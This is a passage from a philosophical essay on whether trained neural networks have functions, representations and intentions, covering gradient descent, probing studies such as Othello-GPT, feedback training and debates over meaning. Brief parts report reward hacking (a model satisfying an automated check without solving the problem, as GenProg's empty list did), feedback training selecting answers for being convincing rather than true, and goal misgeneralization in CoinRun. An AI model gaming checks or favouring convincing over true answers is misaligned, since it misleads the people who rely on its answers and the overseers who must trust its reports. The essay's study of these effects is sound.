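Dividing by *σ*² therefore gives the slope, although the computer has only made random changes and scored them. In the example, suppose the weight is 0 and the two mutations are +0.1 and −0.1, so *σ*² is 0.01. The mutants' errors are 8.41 and 9.61.

Average of mutation × error: (0.1 × 8.41 − 0.1 × 9.61) / 2 = −0.06

Estimated slope: −0.06 / 0.01 = −6

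This is the true slope, and with *η* = 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6, as before.

Evolution strategies blend the mutants instead of choosing among them. In 2021, the physicist Stephen Whitelam and colleagues proved a similar result for a search that accepts or rejects each mutant. The search always accepts a mutant that lowers the error. It sometimes accepts one that raises the error, but less often when the increase is larger. When the mutations are small, the average of many runs follows the path of gradient descent, and a single run follows it with random noise. Where the slope is steeper, harmful mutants raise the error more, so the search rejects more of them and the weights move downhill faster.

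Gradient descent therefore directs change without foresight. The gradient contains only what testing many slightly different settings of the weights would have revealed, and gives no sign of a much better setting far away. One could still object that selection requires variants that actually lose, which gradient descent doesn't produce, and two processes can follow the same path with different kinds of history. But the selected-effects theory appeals to selection to explain how a thing can be there because of what it does. Gradient descent explains this too, so trained weights can have selected-effects functions whether or not we call the process selection.

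### What next-word prediction rewards

Language models learn to predict text in a first stage of training called pre-training. The usual error is −log₂ of the probability the network gave to the token that comes next. Suppose a passage begins "The capital of Poland is", and the network gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5 and "Kraków" a probability of 0.01. If the next word is "Warsaw", the error is 1 bit. If the author mistakenly wrote "Kraków", the error is 6.6 bits, and gradient descent makes "Kraków" more likely in that context, because the calculation uses the word the author wrote and no facts about Poland.

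Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the numbers inside such a network could refer to anything beyond text. They compare this to a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised about older AI systems. Someone who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese can look up any word, but will find only more words. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be about something. The state must have a causal or informational link to the thing, and the system must have a function that involves the world. The link is easier to establish, since text about Birmingham exists partly because of Birmingham, and we too are linked to Aristotle through texts. The function is harder to establish because pre-training rewards a model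 only for matching words to other words.

Word2Vec, a much smaller system from 2013, shows the problem clearly. It is a network that learns to predict missing words from their neighbours. Engineers then take the weights that lead from each word to the network's middle layer, and use this row of numbers, or vector, to stand for the word. Grindrod cites a proof that one version of the method implicitly captures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

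log₂ [*p*(dog, bark) / (*p*(dog) × *p*(bark))]

If two words each have a probability of one in a thousand, they would occur together by chance one time in a million. If they actually occur together one time in 50,000, the value is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

On Papineau's recipe, a state represents the condition that ensures its consumer's behaviour succeeds. We can apply this to the vector for "dog". Its consumer is the rest of the network, which uses it to give "bark" a higher probability, and success is a low prediction error. This succeeds if "bark" tends to appear near "dog" in the text. The vector therefore represents something about words, not the fact that dogs bark. If every dog fell silent and people went on writing as before, the vector would still be accurate.

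Engineers later used such vectors in other programs, for example to translate texts or to pick out the names of people and places. The vectors were useful because they reflect similarities of meaning. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", for instance, is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". People kept copying the vectors for this reason, so on a selectionist theory of artefacts, reflecting similarities of meaning became one of their functions. But this function came from the engineers' choices, not from gradient descent.

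Grindrod argues that pre-training does not give even a large model a function directed at the world. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything would plausibly learn to predict that language very well, so successful prediction does not require any relation between words and things.

This shows that the training procedure alone is not enough to produce functions directed at the world. Training on real text may still produce them, because selected-effects functions depend on what explained success in the actual history. If an engineer ran the Fox and Geese algorithm with random moves in place of the fox's strategy, we would learn nothing about what helped earlier strings beat a real strategy. Words in ordinary text form the patterns they do partly because Warsaw is in Poland and heavy things fall. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that some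 grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. If so, training could select for keeping track of the physical world as a means of predicting text.

A network's internal states could have the function of tracking capital cities even though the reward is narrow. Natural selection favours only what leaves more descendants, but eyes still have the function of seeing, because seeing helped animals leave more descendants. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines a model that has to continue a text in the style of someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from a representation of the true capital and then move away from it, or it might rely directly on statistics about which names go together, without representing any capitals. Both methods could produce the same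 words, so we cannot tell from the reward which one training has produced.

### What feedback training adds

Williams follows Shea in deriving a system's standard of success from the process that stabilised its behaviour. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. On this account, a model with no training beyond pre-training has only the task of prediction, because pre-training does not penalise a likely word for being false.

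Many models go through further training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers train a separate network to predict these preferences as a numerical rating, then adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher ratings. If reviewers reject an answer because it is false, its falsehood helps explain why the model stops giving it. Williams concludes that such a model can have the task of giving answers that fit the facts.

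Coelho Mollo and Millière also think feedback can connect a model's states to the world. Grindrod reports that they suggest two other sources of world-directed functions. A prompt with a worked example may set a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next token, and a model may learn the rules of a game such as noughts and crosses from records of play.

However, reviewers can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" gets the better rating. Training may therefore have selected answers for being convincing, since all the rewarded answers convinced the reviewers and only some were true. But a reviewer who looks up the capital rejects "Sydney" because it is false. Whether a model has the function of answering truthfully thus depends on how its reviewers worked, and it may have this function only for questions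 they could easily check. For some tasks, such as mathematics problems, developers can have a computer check the answers. This removes the reviewers' mistakes, but the model may learn to satisfy the check without solving the problem, as GenProg's empty list satisfied the tests for sorting.

Grindrod doubts that training with feedback could give a model's states their meaning, because he considers it relatively marginal. Most of a model's abilities come from pre-training. Even without further training, the language model GPT-3 improved on earlier models that had been adjusted for particular tasks.

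It is less odd on a selected-effects theory, which does not tie functions to the amount of training. In Avida, instructions that had evolved for other reasons acquired a new function once selection began to remove mutants that had lost EQU. Feedback could do the same for a state that pre-training produced. If the model's ratings would fall whenever the state stopped tracking capitals, gradient descent now preserves the state partly because it tracks them. "Marginal" also no longer describes reinforcement learning well, because developers have made it a much larger part of training since GPT-3.

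### Text that people wrote for a purpose

A language model learns from text whose authors meant something by it, whereas the geese in Fox and Geese learned only from whether the fox beat them. Cappelen and Dever's main example, a network called SmartCredit that scores applicants for bank loans, helps show why this matters. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to the ones human assessors had given. If the assessors were prejudiced against people who follow fans of French film on social media, SmartCredit would learn to mark those people down too. If the designers had instead trained it on records of who repaid their loans, gradient descent would have tended to remove the prejudice, because it would have raised the network's error.

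An engineer could likewise train a network to predict the geese's moves in a thousand recorded games. If the players were mediocre and often left gaps, the network would learn to leave gaps too. A genetic algorithm would discard strings that played this way, because they would lose. Pre-training resembles learning from the recorded games.

Training a neural network copies by means of selection. In Watkins's story, the geneticist Alice breeds flies to send a message. Selection puts the message into the genome, but Alice had it before she began. A language model's training text also exists beforehand, and the error measures how well the model matches it. The search for a winning string for Fox and Geese was different, because nobody had such a string before it began.

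The comparison with Alice's message is incomplete, because a model usually can't store all its training text word for word, and it also has to predict passages it wasn't trained on. It therefore needs general patterns, many of which no author stated. Nobody wrote down the numerical step from "king" to "queen", or the weights that produce it. The information in a language model is both copied and selected, because people supplied the regularities in the text and gradient descent found weights that reproduce them.

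Copying might make a model's words meaningful even if its internal states are not about anything. Grindrod argues for this using Millikan's theory of language, which holds that people keep reproducing a word because using it benefits both speakers and hearers, and that each new use is meaningful if this history helps to explain it. A model produces "Warsaw" because of how people have used that word. An ant whose track in the sand happens to spell a sentence, by contrast, has not said anything, because the history of the words had nothing to do with the track. Grindrod also draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished people who know a named thing directly, and can add to what their community knows about it, from people who only use the name. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, so we all only use his name, and Grindrod thinks language models are in this position with every name.

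A photocopied letter also has meaning, but we don't conclude that the photocopier has states about the letter's subject. Besides meaningful output, Grindrod requires that the model has become sensitive to the factors that lead people to use a word. He admits that a word's history explains a model's use of it differently from a person's. On Millikan's view, people go on using a word partly because hearers respond to it usefully. During pre-training, nobody responds to what the model produces. During feedback training, reviewers act as hearers, because their reactions help determine which words the model goes on using.

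When a language model learns from people's words, it does not acquire their intentions. Someone who writes "keep off the ice" wants to protect her readers. Her intention helps to explain why the words are in the training text, and so why a model may later produce them. But she did not mean to instruct a neural network, and the model's error would be the same if she had typed the words as a joke. The engineer's intentions counted in Maynard Smith's handwritten program because she wrote the program to carry them out. "Programmed by selection, and not by the engineer" therefore describes a language model's weights much better than it describes what the model says, because nobody wrote the weights, but many people wrote the sentences the model learned from.

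## Tests for representations and intentions in trained networks

The planning program imagined earlier kept a target corner in its memory, so the engineer could change the corner and see whether the geese drove the fox somewhere else. Nobody labels the memory of a trained network, so researchers first have to find out which of its internal states, if any, correspond to a corner, a disc on a board or a word still to come. They may then claim that a state carries information about such a thing, that the network uses this information, or that the network intends something. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

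### Reading a state and changing it

When a trained network processes an input, each unit computes a number, called an activation, that depends on the input and the network's fixed weights. In probing, researchers record the activations for many inputs and train a separate, usually much smaller program, called a probe, to predict some variable from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. If a probe predicts the variable well for new inputs, the activations carry correlational information about it.

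A network may not use the information that a probe can read from it. Suppose a network receives two binary digits and has to output the first. One unit copies the first digit, and another copies the second. A probe can read the second digit perfectly, but the output never depends on it. Researchers can show this by intervening on the units while the network is running. Switching the first unit from 0 to 1 changes the output, but switching the second does not. Thompson applied the same test to the cells of his chip.

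Goldstein and Levinstein describe another way a probe can mislead. If a network retains only the list of moves in a board game, a powerful probe could learn the rules during its own training and compute the board position from the moves, even though nothing in the network corresponds to the board. Accidental matches can also mislead. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a property grows with the size of the network. Other researchers had reported that the internal states of different large networks were becoming more alike, but much of this similarity disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for accidental matches.

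Interventions can mislead too, because almost any large disturbance changes what a network does. They are most convincing when researchers predict the new output in advance.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received only lists of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, and learned to predict the next square. The researchers did not supply the rules or indicate that the squares form a grid.

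After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization alone can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. On a transformer with random weights, nonlinear probes were wrong about a quarter of the time, which suggests that they were not working out the board by themselves.

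To test for use, the researchers chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed three moves, they took the network's top three predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed, so one wrong prediction made two errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the predictions the network made before the edit. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and there the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is especially good evidence, because no training game could have shown the network which moves are legal on such a board.

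Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Neel Nanda and colleagues found otherwise in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). A linear probe works well if it looks for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. To see why the choice matters, let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the disc is then

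colour = *m* × *t*

where +1 is black and −1 is white. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but can't multiply them, so it may fail to find the colour even when both numbers are there to read. Nanda and colleagues could also control the network's predictions by adding simple vectors to its activations. Their result bears on the indeterminacy of content, because "this disc is mine" now looks like a better description of the state than "this disc is black". It also shows that researchers can miss a representation by probing for the wrong variable.

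Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on mixtures of two games. In one variant, a move deletes the trapped discs instead of changing their colour. The directions that linear probes found for this variant and the standard game were only moderately similar (about 0.67 on a scale where 1 means identical). Yet when the researchers edited the variant's board with the standard game's probe, the edits worked nearly as well as with the variant's own probe. Another variant kept the standard rules but gave every square a different token. The similarity between the probes for these two games was initially 0.03. After a single rotation of the activation space at each layer, it rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes rotated in the same way. The network had therefore learned much the same structure for two unrelated sets of symbols, so the structure does not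 depend on particular symbols.

### Planets without a law of gravity

Whether a network like this has a "world model" depends partly on the definition. Chawla and colleagues require only an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) uses the term for a mapping of a world that ideally preserves its structure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues instead test whether a network uses the supposed world model when it learns something new from a little data.

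Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. When the researchers searched for a formula to summarize the model's force predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

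Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. They assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a network further on a few examples, and checked its answers for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and often give different answers for different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for giving identical boards the same answer, and an untrained one scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84.

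This is consistent with the earlier interventions. Li and colleagues changed the activations of a network that was still doing its original task, whereas Vafa and colleagues changed the weights and gave the network another task. A network can use a state to choose legal moves without using it to learn another task. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks tend to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained a network of another type to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. A selected-effects theory would predict roughly this, because the original training rewarded only the prediction of moves. The network's states may represent only the aspects of the board that determine which moves are legal.

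In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure with the planets to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

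The number of positions matters because of how motion works. If Δ*t* is a short time step and *a* is the acceleration due to gravity, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + *a* × (Δ*t*)²

Suppose a network predicts the position of a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units that make its acceleration 1, with a time step of 0.2. The planet's horizontal coordinate is 1.000 now and was 0.980 one step ago. Without gravity, the next value would be 1.020. Gravity subtracts 0.040, which gives the correct 0.980. A network given only two positions therefore needs something like the force, but one given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

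| Positions the network could see | *R*² for force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks given more positions made better long-range predictions, so the most accurate network was not the most Newtonian. Liu and colleagues say that the transformers with short context windows compute gravitational forces internally. Their evidence comes from linear probes, which show that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Even the network they call Keplerian contains much information about force, because the force and the ellipse depend on the same positions. An experimenter could settle whether a network uses the information by changing the activations that encode force and checking whether the planet's predicted path changes by the right amount.

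### From boards to language

Probes of language models are harder to interpret, because structure in the text can resemble structure in the world. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a problem much like that of Harnad's Chinese dictionary. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers and learns to answer messages about coconuts, but has no way to connect the signals with coconuts.

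Williams considers the possible answer that a network's states can mirror the things that words refer to. In a 2021 study he discusses, the similarities between the activations produced by colour words modestly but significantly matched the similarities between the colours themselves. Other researchers used linear probes to read the dates of events and the locations of landmarks from a model's activations. Williams replies that such correspondences are easy to find, since almost any structure mirrors many others. The match may be a coincidence, or the activations may mirror how people use words like "violet" and "purple", which in turn mirrors the colours. He holds that a correspondence with the world gives states their content only if the system uses the correspondence and this use explains the system's success.

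If researchers edited a model's state for a landmark and the model began to give directions to the new location, the match between the state and the location would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. The result would not show whether the model uses the state as information about the place or about the words associated with it, because both would lead to the same directions.

### A coin at the end of the level

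*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment on the goals of trained networks. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent had been rewarded for reaching the coin, but throughout training it could have collected the coin just as well by always heading right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the training levels was enough to remove the problem. The trained agent then also went for coins in other places.

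In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could be due to the standard agent having learned to avoid monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the standard agent's success rate might have looked like evidence that it was trying to find the coin.

This agent's behaviour doesn't show that it has a goal in the sense an intention requires, although researchers say it has the "wrong goal". It might represent the end of the level and choose actions that lead there, or it might have learned to press "right" and jump over obstacles without representing the end. Changing a stored destination, as with the planner's corner, would help to tell which explanation is correct.

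### Words that a model prepares in advance

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a language model would need both internal representations and stable dispositions to act in order to have beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a desire to win would not easily explain the behaviour of a model that tries to win a game under one wording of the instructions but plays aimlessly under another. They consider language models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of planning.

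In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic intervened on something like a plan in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Internal states associated with "rabbit" were already active before the model produced the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed these states, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added states associated with "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

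The state does more than carry information, since it affects what the model writes several words later. It also works somewhat like a goal, because the model wrote intervening words that suited the new ending. But the edits do not show whether the model is committed to that ending, as the imagined planner was to its route. The model might switch if a slightly better ending became available halfway through the line. A model can also prepare to end a line with "rabbit" without intending to communicate anything about rabbits.

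### Whether meaning needs an intention to communicate

That last kind of intention is central to Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that language models' outputs are meaningless because words have literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which language models lack.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. A woman sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could mean something different in another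 language, and a speaker's intention helps determine which language she is using.

The intentions they require are modest. A speaker need not be able to describe them. She only needs internal states that correspond to things, and a thought composed of these states that explains why she says what she does. So their second premise is partly a claim about the internal states of language models, which researchers can test by probing and intervention. Othello-GPT, the network that Li and colleagues trained, already has states that correspond to squares and explain its moves, although it has nobody to communicate with.

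One of their arguments for the second premise relies on a mistake about how transformers work. They write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true of the word's starting vector, but as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates that vector with information from the words before it. After "the cave was dark and a", the later vectors for "bat" can differ from those after "the cricketer picked up a". Researchers could swap these later vectors and see whether the model continues with text about the animal or about cricket. If the continuation changed as expected, the model would be distinguishing the two senses internally, although that alone would not amount to an intention to communicate one of them.

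Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that words can refer because of their history, whatever their user intends. In an example of theirs that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano, and her only belief about him is false, because Gödel proved it. Yet when she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano. She can refer to him because she picked up his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think the same is true of language models, whose training text consists of words with histories of meaningful use.

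Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark no longer refers to the emperor. To inherit a name's reference, a person must intend to use it as others did. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this objection. They say that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it.

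Kripke's example shows that a new intention can break the link with a name's history. It is less clear that maintaining the link requires an intention, since Lucy does nothing special to keep talking about Peano. History is therefore a plausible source of reference for names like his. It is a weaker answer to the ambiguity of "bat", because both meanings have a long history of use and something else has to select one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow one exception. If someone overhears the sentence about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind the speaker meant, the original speaker's intention determines which kind the report is about. A model that composes a new sentence usually has no single original speaker whose intention could determine its meaning.

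Hattiangadi and Schoubye also contrast language models with photocopiers. A photocopy of a book has meaning because the machine preserves what the author wrote, whereas a language model recombines its sources. This is a real difference, but people also recombine words, and the words in a sentence can keep their meanings even when the sentence is new. It is unresolved whether the model's context, internal states or readers can settle what the words leave open. Hattiangadi and Schoubye choose the readers, who on their view pretend that a competent speaker produced the text. They call the meaning readers find this way "ersatz", though often useful for learning things.

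### Sampling, commitment and correct answers

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models have intrinsic intentionality, his term for original intentionality. His main concern is moral responsibility, which he argues requires an agent who makes commitments and recognizes its actions as its own. Transformers, he argues, only compute probabilities for the next token and then draw one at random.

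Keshet is right that drawing at random is not choosing. But developers can remove the randomness by having a model always take the most probable token, and this doesn't make the model any more or less of an agent. A plan could affect the output before the draw, when the network computes the probabilities. Describing this computation as statistical doesn't rule out a plan, just as describing a brain as a network of firing cells doesn't rule one out. Keshet also requires agents to recognize their actions as their own, which is stricter than the conditions for a modest intention. A model could meet those conditions without being morally responsible for anything, so his conclusion about responsibility may be correct even if some models have intentions.

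Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes that a system knows a domain if a description of fixed length lets it produce an unlimited number of independent outputs. A short multiplication procedure can handle larger numbers without growing, whereas a table of the 100 products of single digits has to grow to cover them. Choi defines meaning over a domain as a selection and ordering of functions that produces correct outputs, and concludes that, wherever we can specify what counts as correct, Searle was wrong to hold that rules for manipulating symbols are not enough for meaning.

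The definition separates generalizing from memorizing but doesn't settle what the symbols are about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that the truth table for "and" also describes an electrical circuit that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. The table is correct for both, so correctness alone can't show whether it is about propositions or voltages. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality to separate work.
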